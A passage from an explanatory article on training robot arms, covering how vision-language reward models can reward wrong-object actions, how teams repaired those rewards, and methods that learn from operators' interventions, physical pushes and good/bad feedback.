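Luo and colleagues also rescored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to nearly zero, so Robometer's scores do depend on the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", it still scored runs that opened the middle drawer higher than runs that opened the top one, so its scores hardly depend on which drawer the instruction names. This is not goal misgeneralization, because the reward itself is wrong.

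### Why successes and wrong-object runs grow together

Suppose the packing arm should pack a jar that stands beside a tin. It packs the jar in 40% of runs, packs the tin in 10% and packs nothing in 50%. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. As a rough picture of training, multiply each share by its score:

Jar: 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36

Tin: 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06

Nothing: 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05

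Dividing by the total, 0.47, gives new shares of about 77%, 13% and 11%. That total is also the average score at the start, and the share of every outcome that scores above it grows. The share for packing the tin grows even though the model scores it clearly below packing the jar, because most of the other runs scored lower.

In a second round the average score is 0.78, above the tin's 0.6, so the tin's share falls to about 10%. More training would eventually remove the error in this example, but only because the tin runs compete with the jar runs. Suppose instead that the jar is easy to reach in 40% of cartons, where the arm always packs it, and that in the other 60% the arm packs either the tin or nothing. The tin runs then compete only with failures, which score 0.1. Their share of all runs rises from 10% to 33% after one round and 53% after two, while the jar's share stays at 40%.

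An error can also become more common when it scores almost as high as a success. In the drawer task, the average score was 0.32 at the start, while wrong-drawer runs scored 0.61 and successes scored 0.64. By this rule, wrong-drawer runs would keep becoming more common until the average passed 0.61.

Luo and colleagues use an exponential version of the rule, which describes the best policy when training also penalises moving away from the starting policy:

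new share of a run ∝ old share × e^(r/β)

When β is large, the penalty is strong and the policy changes little. An outcome then becomes more common exactly when its average score is above that of the runs it competes with. When β is small, the very highest scores matter most, and if wrong-object runs get those scores, they can replace successes too. In one experiment where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, wrong-drawer runs rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that would at least have been visible to anyone tracking the success rate.

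The team also tested the rule's predictions on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a similar cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube stood there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted trouble when the wrong cube stood in the higher-scoring position. In that case, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In the two arrangements where they predicted no trouble, wrong-cube stacks fell from 18% to zero.

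### Repairing the reward

The repair removes the credit that a run earns by moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated run, the program restores the saved state for each of the eight frames that Robometer will score. It puts the unnamed objects back where they started, leaves the robot and the named object as they were, and renders the frames again. If the robot moved the wrong drawer, the new frames show its arm beside a drawer that hasn't moved. The average score of these wrong-drawer runs fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successful runs fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

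Training on the re-rendered frames raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own measure. In the troublesome stacking arrangement, it eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from moving them back.

A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, made the policy worse. Successful runs nearly always nudged another drawer, and successes fell from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. The re-rendering method needs a simulator that can put objects back, so it can't be used for an arm that learns directly on the factory floor and has only real camera frames.

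Another option is to return to a classifier for the single task. Luo and colleagues started from a different policy and trained it using the output of a small classifier as the reward. The classifier had been trained on 384 labelled attempts. Success rose by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures, and multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score made no measurable difference. General reward models reduce the need for labelling, but a few hundred labels for the actual task may be more useful than a model trained on a million other recordings.

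### Checks before trusting a reward model

The most useful check takes place before any training:

1. Run the starting policy between about 100 and 500 times in the situations it will face.
2. Sort the runs into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, by watching the videos if no simulator can do it.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object runs with that of the runs they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to produce more of them.

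Luo and colleagues applied this check in nine studies, and it gave the right answer each time. They made seven of the predictions before training. The check used 120 to 512 runs, while training once used 5,040. It also works on real video. In the starting policy's trials on the real arm, wrong-drawer runs averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all runs. However, the nine studies cover only two tasks, and the check can't predict behaviour that the starting policy never shows. Deciding which runs compete also takes judgement, as the stacking task shows.

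An overall accuracy figure is still useful. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. But evaluators should also report accuracy by type of failure, with wrong destinations among the first types listed. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that VLMs detect drops far more often than wrong destinations and that larger versions of a model score about the same as smaller ones, so using a larger model is unlikely to solve the problem. Training on more varied failures may help, and *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) provides 29,500 labelled recordings from 50 tasks for this purpose.

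Another easy test is to change the instruction. The operator can score the same video of the arm packing a tin twice, once for "pack the jar" and once for "pack the tin". If the scores barely differ, the arm can get its reward for packing the wrong object.

Once training starts, someone should regularly sort a sample of new runs by hand, without seeing the scores, and count wrong objects and broken jars separately from successes. If wrong-object runs increase, the reward has to change, because training more gently will only slow the increase.

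## Training on the actions people take when they correct the robot

A reward model can only score what the arm has done, but an operator who uses the hand controller to lower a jar into its compartment shows the arm what to do. The simplest way to use her actions is *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to output the action a person took in each recorded state. Imitation learning doesn't need a reward, so it can't exploit a flawed one, but it has a different problem.

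### How small errors grow

If the operator records a few hundred clean packing runs and the arm learns to copy them, it will still make small errors. It might grip a jar a centimetre too low, so that the jar hangs at an angle. The operator gripped every jar properly, so the recordings don't show a jar hanging at that angle. The arm therefore has no example to copy, and its next action will probably be worse.

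A worst-case calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Let the arm make an error with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar states, and assume that after its first error it never finds its way back. In a task of T steps, a first error spoils that step and every later one, so the expected number of bad steps is at most:

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

For ε = 0.001, this comes to about 5 bad steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of bad steps. An arm that could recover immediately from each error would average only εT bad steps, which is 0.1 in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

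The robot arm needs examples from the states that its own errors lead to. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to collect them. The robot runs its current policy, an expert labels each state it reaches with the action she would have taken, and the robot trains again on all the data so far. As long as the robot produces crooked jars, each round adds examples of what to do with them.

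People find it awkward to label the right wrist motion while the arm is doing something else. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore has the expert intervene by taking control of the robot, and her actions while in control become the new training examples. Operators still collect corrections in much the same way, and newer methods differ mainly in how they use the recorded data.

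### Giving corrections more weight

Most of a deployment log shows the robot working alone, and corrections make up a small part of it. Sirius, the system that Liu and colleagues built, therefore sorts every step into one of four classes: demonstrations, the robot acting alone, interventions, and the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention. It then imitates all the data, but multiplies each step's contribution by a weight:

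weight of a class = desired share of training / actual share of the log

Interventions get half of the training, whatever their share of the log. The actions just before an intervention get none, because the operator presumably stepped in on account of them. Fifteen actions correspond to about two seconds, the average time their operator took to react. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other actions fill the rest. With invented shares for the packing arm, the weights come out like this:

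| Kind of step | Share of the log | Share of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot alone | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Just before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Intervention | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of deployment and retraining on two simulated tasks (fitting a nut over a peg and hanging a tool on a hook) and two real ones (inserting gears and packing a coffee pod into a drawer). Sirius had the highest success rate on all four, beating the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. One of those methods, Intervention Weighted Regression, also gives interventions half the weight but treats everything else as a single class, so dividing the remaining data into finer classes seems to help. Removing the special treatment of any one class lowered performance. Raising the interventions' share of the weight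 above one half also made the policy worse, probably because the training data became less varied.

The corrected runs were also the most useful ones to keep. In the nut task, the team kept only 500 of more than 3,000 runs, discarding those with the fewest interventions first, and the policy trained on them did at least as well as one trained on the full log. The real-arm results are less certain than the simulated ones because they come from one trained policy per method, with 32 trials each, and each task had a single operator, whose reaction time and tolerance for risk shaped the data.

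Giving the arm's mistake zero weight in training keeps the arm from copying it, but doesn't teach the arm what to do instead.

### Mixing corrections into reinforcement learning

A policy that imitates corrections will also imitate their slowness and clumsiness. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, instead learns from the operator's actions as experience and uses a reward to evaluate them. The reward comes from a success classifier and stays at zero until the task is complete.

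The system stores experience in two buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 complete human demonstrations, and the other buffer collects every step taken during training. Only the steps the operator takes when she takes over from the robot are also added to the demonstration buffer. Each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer.

This makes corrections count for more without explicit weights. Suppose the second buffer holds 20,000 steps, of which 2,000 are corrections, and the demonstration buffer holds the same 2,000 plus 3,000 from demonstrations. Each correction step is then five times as likely to be drawn as one of the robot's own steps. The ratio changes as the robot gathers more of its own experience, but human data always makes up at least half of each batch.

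From each batch, the learner updates its Q-values towards r + γQ(s′, a′), then shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values. Here a′ is the action the robot's current policy would choose next, not the one the operator took, though that alone doesn't settle whether the rule ignores interruptions. If the operator took a detour to a reward, a shorter route to the same reward has a higher value because later rewards are discounted more.

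The tasks included inserting a memory module into a motherboard, assembling a shelf, fitting a timing belt over pulleys with two arms, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. HIL-SERL succeeded in every evaluation trial, usually 100 per task, while imitation policies averaged a 49.7% success rate. On most tasks, the imitation policies were trained using HG-DAgger, with as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions. For the Jenga task and for flipping an object in a pan, where intervening is impractical, they were trained on 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively. HIL-SERL averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours on nearly every task, but 6 hours for the timing belt.

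Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but still no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time on the memory module, 0% on a car dashboard panel, and 100% on flipping the object. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting to contact, and least when a single good swing is enough.

### Telling a VLA which actions were better than expected

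HIL-SERL trains a small network for one task. Large VLAs are harder to train this way, partly because many of them generate actions by gradually refining random noise. The usual reinforcement learning formulas need a probability for each action, which these models don't readily provide. RECAP, which Physical Intelligence published in *π∗0.6* in November 2025, avoids this problem by turning the reward into an extra input.

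First, the robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert corrects the robot during some of the attempts. A second network, the value function, then learns to predict the total reward from each moment to the end of the attempt. Each step has a reward of -1 and a failure adds a large penalty, so in a successful attempt the value is minus the number of steps left.

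The gap between result and prediction, which PPO also uses, is called the *advantage* of an action. Suppose the value is −100, meaning that the network expects 100 more steps. Fifty steps later the value is −40. The robot has used 50 steps and expects 40 more, so it is 10 steps ahead:

A = −50 + (−40) − (−100) = +10

If the value had been −70 at that point, the advantage would have been −20. RECAP compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and labels the action as positive or negative in a short piece of text. The VLA then learns by imitation from all the data, including the bad actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected.

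Corrections automatically get the positive label, regardless of the value function's estimate. Physical Intelligence justifies this by assuming that experts always correct well, but doesn't expect corrections to be enough on their own. Taking over disrupts the run, experts vary in quality, and interventions are a poor way to teach subtler things such as speed. Corrections are meant to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't have found.

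RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Successes per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the starting level after the second.

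It is hard to tell how much the corrections added. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without corrections raised output per hour by 50%. In another experiment without corrections, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. Practice with accurate success labels evidently improves performance a lot by itself, at least for a robot that starts out fairly competent.

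### When the corrections are poor

RECAP's automatic positive label is risky if the corrections are bad, and the Q-OIL study found that they often are. The problem is worse for humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, an operator in a motion-capture suit controls a humanoid's whole body and both hands. To take over, she has to match the pose of a robot that is usually close to failing. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull a hand back or take time to adjust to the pose. The policy trained with HG-DAgger copied these behaviors. It often hesitated, and on both test tasks it did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

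ROVE divides each corrected run into the robot's attempt, the operator's fumbling as they adapt, and the recovery. Each step carries a penalty of 1, as in RECAP, and the end of the adaptation phase carries a further penalty of 500. The attempt and the adaptation therefore get low values, while the recovery, which comes after the large penalty, keeps a high one.

The value function also has to cope with recoveries of very different quality. Suppose that from the same awkward position, half the recorded recoveries take 100 steps and half take 300. The average value is −200, and a learner that aims for the average will regard anything slightly quicker as good. ROVE gives more weight to outcomes that beat its current estimate. With a weight of 0.9 for better outcomes and 0.1 for worse ones, the estimate V settles where the two pulls balance:

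0.9 × (−100 − V) = 0.1 × (V + 300), so V = −120

The slow recoveries now look clearly worse than expected, so the policy learns to avoid them. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on putting bread into a toaster. ROVE also did better than RECAP on average, though both comparisons cover only these two tasks. A person still has to decide where to draw the line between adaptation and recovery.

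*BEE* starts from the observation that a correction can be reliable in one direction and arbitrary in another. When the operator lowers a jar, she may always bring it down to the same height but approach from a different side each time. BEE leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy that adjusts its proposed actions. Another network learns from the log how people correct each proposal, and predicts both the average correction and its spread σ for every dimension of the action. The small policy then looks for the action with the highest Q-value while keeping this quantity below a limit:

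average over dimensions of (action − predicted human action)² / σ²

If the spread is 1 mm in height and 10 mm sideways, a 5 mm deviation counts as 25 in height and 0.25 sideways, so the arm has to follow the operator closely in height but has more freedom sideways.

On three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE averaged 91.2% success. RLT, a similar method that makes no such distinction, averaged 57.5% with the same amount of data. DSRL, which can't use corrections, averaged 42.1%, and the unmodified VLA averaged 38.8%. The largest difference was in hanging up a bag of snacks, where BEE succeeded 85% of the time, RLT 21.7% and the VLA alone 0%. Part of the gap is because RLT learns more slowly. On plugging in a phone charger, it scored 58.3%, below the 90% of the VLA it started from, but reached 96.7% with about three times as much data.

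BEE relies on people being consistent where it matters. If a badly placed hand controller makes an operator tilt every jar the same way, BEE would make the arm keep that tilt too. Recording several operators would help, since they are less likely to share the habit.

### Letting software decide when to step in

All these methods need somebody to watch the robot and judge when to take over. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives most of this work to a second learner, added to an unchanged HIL-SERL system. At regular decision points, this learner chooses whether to leave the robot's policy in control, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a short program of prepared movements based on the objects' estimated positions. Its reward is the task reward minus penalties for each use of assistance and for long actions, so it learns to help only when doing so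 raises the task reward by more than the penalties. The system stores the assisted steps in both buffers, as it does with an operator's corrections.

If assistance works well early on, the second learner could easily keep choosing it, and the robot's own policy would get no practice and no test of whether it has improved. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly makes the policy run for a stretch without assistance. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After repeated passes, the unassisted stretches get longer.

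On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, Lin and colleagues report that their method had an 89.67% success rate and a human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 83.67% and 54.03% for HIL-SERL. UniIntervene, an earlier version with fixed rules for intervening, matched HIL-SERL's success rate with an intervention rate of 18.84%. It did slightly better than the new method at wiping a whiteboard.

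The 0.77% figure counts only human interventions. That rate would fall sharply as soon as this software took over, before the robot had learned anything, so anyone using it to track progress needs a separate count of automatic interventions. People remain responsible for safety and can still override everything.

### Many robots, one policy

A fleet of robots collects experience faster, but someone has to watch each robot that needs corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested how well this scales, using up to 96 two-armed AgiBot robots that share one VLA. The team first used HG-DAgger on many robots at once. Average success over five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone and its accessories into a box, rose from 36.3% to 81.0%.

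Adding robots helped only up to a point. Success levelled off on two of the harder tasks and fell on a third, possibly because the operators couldn't watch so many robots properly. Human skill may also limit success, since a policy that copies people will rarely do much better than they do. Six people who controlled the robots by hand succeeded in about 81% of attempts, almost exactly the average that HG-DAgger reached. This could be a coincidence, because the match is less close on single tasks (on charging a phone, HG-DAgger reached 60% and people 72%).

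The next stage used no further corrections. Operators only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure. The method works in four steps:

1. Store the robots' successful attempts as examples to imitate.
2. When an attempt fails, take up to three seconds of it from shortly before the end.
3. Search the successful attempts of the whole fleet for the ten passages that most resemble those seconds, and extend each by a second in both directions.
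4. Imitate these passages more often than the rest.

If one arm drops a jar at the carton's flap, the fleet practises what other arms did at the flap when they succeeded. Average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3% in 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. Success at packing the phone, the only task that used all 96 robots, rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The other tasks used 16 or 32 robots. With 16 robots, success at packing the phone was 86.7%, and it dropped to 64.2% when the robots imitated all successes equally.

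With only eight robots, the policy fell below its starting level on phone packing and stool assembly, perhaps because too few of the failures had a matching success. The method also needs a policy that already succeeds fairly often, which the corrections had provided here. Operators still had to judge every attempt, and the 96 robots made 9,834 of them in a single day.

### Recovering from a mistake without preventing it

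Suppose the arm swings each jar too fast, so the jar tips in the gripper and the operator takes over to straighten it. After some training, the arm straightens the jar by itself. The operator no longer intervenes and the jars arrive whole, but the arm still swings too fast and tips every jar. It has learned to recover from the mistake but not to prevent it. Straightening each jar takes extra time, and eventually one will slip out before the arm can straighten it.

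The timing of corrections makes this likely. The operator takes over after the jar has tipped, so her actions don't show how to swing a jar that is still upright. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in training on such corrections. It keeps only the part of each corrected run from the last takeover to the end, because the earlier actions were poor or inconsistent. This worked well as measured by success rate, the usual measure. After three rounds, a robot hand succeeded in 95% of trials at pulling out a tissue and 65% at picking up a soft toy, compared with 80% and 20% for similar training that didn't favour the corrections. But a trial counts as a success even if the hand fumbles before recovering, so these rates don't show how often it grasped cleanly the first time.

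Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the success at the end of a rescued run also counts in favour of the mistake. Say a careful swing leads to a packed jar ten steps later, nine times out of ten. A fast swing tips the jar, but the operator always saves it and the run succeeds after 15 steps. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the recorded returns average:

Careful swing: 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81

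Fast swing, with the operator's help: 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86

The log makes tipping the jar look like the better choice, but if the arm alone would save only one tipped jar in five, the true value of the fast swing is about 0.17. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger for learners that train on recorded returns. RECAP's value function also trains on recorded returns, though attempts that nobody rescued will bring its estimate back down. HIL-SERL's developers similarly warn that long interventions that end in success inflate the estimated values, especially early in training. They advise operators to make short, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

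ReF-HIL gives up to ten of the robot's actions before each intervention a lower value than the action that a reference policy trained on successful human experience would have taken. People can also mark a state as beyond rescue, which gives it the value of a failure. On five real tasks, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. But at ten actions per second, the window before an intervention covers at most one second, and the operator of Sirius needed about two seconds to react. If the arm's operator is that slow, the window will include the jar tipping but miss the fast swing that caused it.

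After the value of a mistake is lowered, the robot still has to find a better action. The most direct remedy is for a person to put the jar back upright, return the arm to where it was before the swing, and demonstrate the swing properly. The fleet method does something similar automatically by looking up how other robots got through the same moment successfully. It also includes about a second before and after each matching passage. Without that extra footage, success on phone packing fell from 86.7% to 57.5%.

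To find out whether a robot has this problem, someone has to watch complete runs and count how often the jar tips, including the times the arm saves it.

### What to log at each intervention

Most of these methods need information that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. For each intervention, the log should contain:

- The camera images, robot states and actions from at least the five seconds before it, since the mistake often comes well before the takeover.
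- A marker on every step that shows whether the policy, a person or other software was in control.
- The action the policy proposed as well as the action the person took. *BEE* learns from the difference between them, whereas RLT overwrites the proposal and loses it.
- The times when the person took over, when her actions began to help and when she returned control. The middle one usually has to come from watching the video later.
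- The type of intervention: a stop, a short correction, a takeover to the end of the task, or a state beyond rescue.
- The reason, chosen from a short list, such as a mistake, a lack of progress, or a colleague in the way. Without it, training will treat every intervention as evidence of a mistake.
- The outcome of the run, and whether the robot or the person completed the task.
- The operator and the version of the policy. Reaction times and habits differ between people, and a correction of last month's policy may concern a mistake that the current one no longer makes.

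Runs without interventions belong in the log too, with a note of whether anyone was watching. Keeping every run whole and filtering in the training program is also safer, because if the two-second window turns out to be too short, the team can widen it and train again on the same data.

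## Inferring the person's goal from a correction

Suppose the operator leaves her laptop on the bench and pushes the arm aside as it carries a jar over the keyboard. A robot that imitates her may learn only to swerve at that spot. If she then moves the laptop to the other end of the bench, the robot could still swerve at the old spot and carry the next jar over the keyboard. A robot can instead treat her push as evidence about what she wants, look for a reward that would explain it, and plan its own path under that reward.

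### From a push to a new reward

The usual assumption is that the person's reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a path such as its length, the jar's height above the bench or its closeness to the laptop:

R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ (xi) is a path, Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values, and θ (theta) is the list of weights. The robot can compute the features but doesn't know the weights.

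Bajcsy and colleagues published a way to learn the weights from pushes in 2017, and Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, derive it in full. The robot starts with the path ξR that is best under its current weights. When the person pushes, it bends this path in the direction of the push, keeps the two ends fixed and moves the neighbouring points along smoothly. It takes the result, ξH, as the path she would have preferred. It also assumes that she tends to choose paths with a high reward but doesn't want to push harder than necessary:

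P(ξH | θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξH) − λ‖ξH − ξR‖²)

The constant λ sets how much she dislikes effort. To turn this expression into a probability, the robot would have to add it up over every path she could have chosen, which takes too long while she is pushing. An approximation around the planned path avoids that sum. The robot then looks for the weights that maximise:

θ · [Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)] − ‖θ − θold‖² / 2α

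The first term is the amount by which the corrected path beats the planned one. The second keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and α sets how far one push can move them. The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

θnew = θold + α[Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)]

Each weight therefore shifts in proportion to how much the push changed that feature. In the laptop example, let the weight on path length stay fixed at −1, let the other weights start at 0, and let α = 2:

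| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Difference | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to laptop | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Height above bench | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Now compare a straight route of length 0.5 with a detour of length 0.6 that reduces the closeness to 0.1. Both keep the jar at height 0.6. Before the push, the straight route was better, at −0.5 against −0.6. With the new weights:

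Straight: −0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.92

Detour: −0.6 − 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.78

The arm takes the detour, and it will also avoid the laptop in its new place if it can detect where the laptop is.

The push also lowered the jar slightly, probably by accident, so the arm learns to carry every jar a little lower. Losey and colleagues avoid this by updating only the weight on the feature that changed most, which here leaves the weight on height at 0. In a simulation with a clumsy person who kept pulling the robot towards herself, this rule cut the number of time steps that needed her correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

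Ten volunteers also tested the method by correcting an arm that carried a cup at a bad angle, too high above a table, or over a laptop. The usual controller yields to a push and then returns to its original path. When the arm instead learned from the push, people pushed with less effort and for less time, and the arm followed the desired path more closely. On a seven-point scale, people rated the arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without, but they didn't find the learning arm any more predictable.

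In a second study, twelve people compared the two update rules. Changing one weight at a time worked better when both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed. The one-at-a-time rule protected the angle, which was already right, but the arm learned the height less accurately.

These were small studies of a single type of arm, and nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds. The method also requires a robot that plans by maximising an explicit reward. A VLA doesn't, so an arm that runs on one would need further training with the learned weights as the reward.

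### When the reason is not among the features

Suppose the operator pushes the arm because the jar is passing too close to a colleague's face, but the robot has no feature for distance to people. Her push also changes the jar's height and its distance from the laptop, so the robot updates its weights for those features instead. It learns preferences she didn't mean to express and nothing about avoiding faces. Her next push may have to reverse those changes as well as repeat the original correction.

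Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the robot estimate whether its features can explain a push at all. The estimate compares the actual push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push. If someone wants the jar lower, she will mostly push down. Suppose she pushes down with a force of 5 and sideways with a force of 1, and the only known feature is height. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 5 straight down, so the difference in the formula is 26 − 25 = 1. If she instead pushes sideways with 10 and down with 2, the difference is 104 − 4 = 100. The robot's confidence β is then a hundred times lower, because lowering the jar was probably not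 her goal.

To turn β into a probability, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from twelve people whom they had told what to correct. They then computed β for versions of the robot that did or didn't know the relevant feature. The resulting update is the earlier one with an extra factor c between 0 and 1:

θnew = θold + αc[Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)]

When the features explain the push well, c is close to 1 and the robot learns as before. When they explain it poorly, c is close to 0 and the weights hardly change.

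Another twelve people then corrected an arm that carried a cup. The extra factor brought the arm's path significantly closer to the desired one when the arm lacked the relevant feature, but made no significant difference when the arm had it. People also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the arm any better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

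The check can also fail. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from such a path the robot confidently concluded that the person was trying to avoid the laptop. More varied examples reduced its confidence. Adding features makes such accidents more likely, because some combination of features will more often fit the path. Low confidence can also mean that the features are fine but the person pushed in an odd way.

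Anyone who runs such a robot should still keep a record of the pushes that the robot gives low confidence. If several of them come from the same place, the robot is probably missing a feature there, and asking the operator is the quickest way to find out what it is.

### Letting the person name the feature

A spoken correction can supply the missing feature directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, presents a system called FLEX that separates the work. Words determine which features count, and demonstrations determine their weights. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model edits the robot's features in a fixed order:

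1. *Add.* The model judges whether the existing features can explain the correction. If they can't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
2. *Generalize.* It infers the intention behind the words and widens the features that fit, so that distance to the laptop becomes distance to any electronic device.
3. *Mask.* It goes through the features one at a time and removes those that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

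The robot then fits the weights to demonstrations, assuming that people are more likely to demonstrate paths with a higher reward. Losey and colleagues make a similar assumption about pushes.

Earlier systems could make only one kind of edit. The FLEX team compared their system with ALGAE, which only adds features, and with a method that starts from a long list and only removes them. They also gave the same language model, GPT-4o, the whole job in a single request. The scores below come from simulated navigation, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst:

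| Edits needed | FLEX | Add only | Remove only | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better with a single request. The more interesting test gave a simulated arm five successive corrections and changed the objects between corrections. FLEX found the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

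Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. No one corrected a real robot as it moved, because some of the competing methods produced erratic motions. Participants rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intentions and avoiding unintended consequences. They rated it significantly above the remove-only method only for understanding their intentions. The team later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

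All the tests on the arm used preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, candles away from paper and bowling balls away from wine glasses. A language model can guess these easily, but the FLEX paper predicts that it will do worse on personal or surprising preferences. If the operator wants jars kept away from one laptop because it belongs to her boss, widening the feature to all electronics would be wrong. FLEX also ignores the strength of a request, so "stay *even further* away from the laptop" has no direct effect on the weight. Removal seems the riskiest edit for a working robot, because one wrong answer from the model could delete a feature that protects somebody. It would be sensible to show the operator every change to the list and to prevent corrections from removing safety features.

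### Praise and criticism

An operator without a hand controller may have only two buttons, "good" and "bad". Such *evaluative feedback* is easy to give, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* points out that it rates the action the robot took without showing the best one. What the robot learns depends heavily on how the algorithm interprets a button press.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats each press by the trainer as a score. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the trainer has a hidden function H(s, a) that gives each action in each state a score of −1, 0 or +1. A model learns to predict H from the presses, and the robot takes the action with the highest predicted score, without adding up future scores. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains that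 this can work because a person judging an action she has watched already has its long-term effects in mind.

The method can learn quickly when its model is a neural network. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play a bowling video game. Every agent scored at least as well as its trainer had when playing the game.

However, people's standards change as the robot improves. The operator may praise the arm for getting a jar into the carton at all, then criticise the same clumsy placement a week later. If she presses "good" ten times and "bad" ten times for that placement, a model fitted to all twenty presses will predict a score of about 0.

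COACH, from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), expects this change. It treats a press as a judgement of the action relative to the robot's current behaviour, and therefore as an estimate of the advantage. "Good" makes the action more likely and "bad" makes it less likely. The early praise and the later criticism no longer conflict, because the clumsy placement was better than the arm's usual behaviour at first and worse than it later. The paper's experiments confirmed that people's feedback does depend on the current policy, and its developers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours. (A different algorithm with the same name, which appears in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), has the teacher say whether an action should be larger or smaller.)

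People don't seem to give praise as if the learner were accumulating it, which is a problem for methods that treat praise as ordinary reward and maximise its long-run sum. One version of TAMER, in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), takes this approach using a learned model of the person's feedback.

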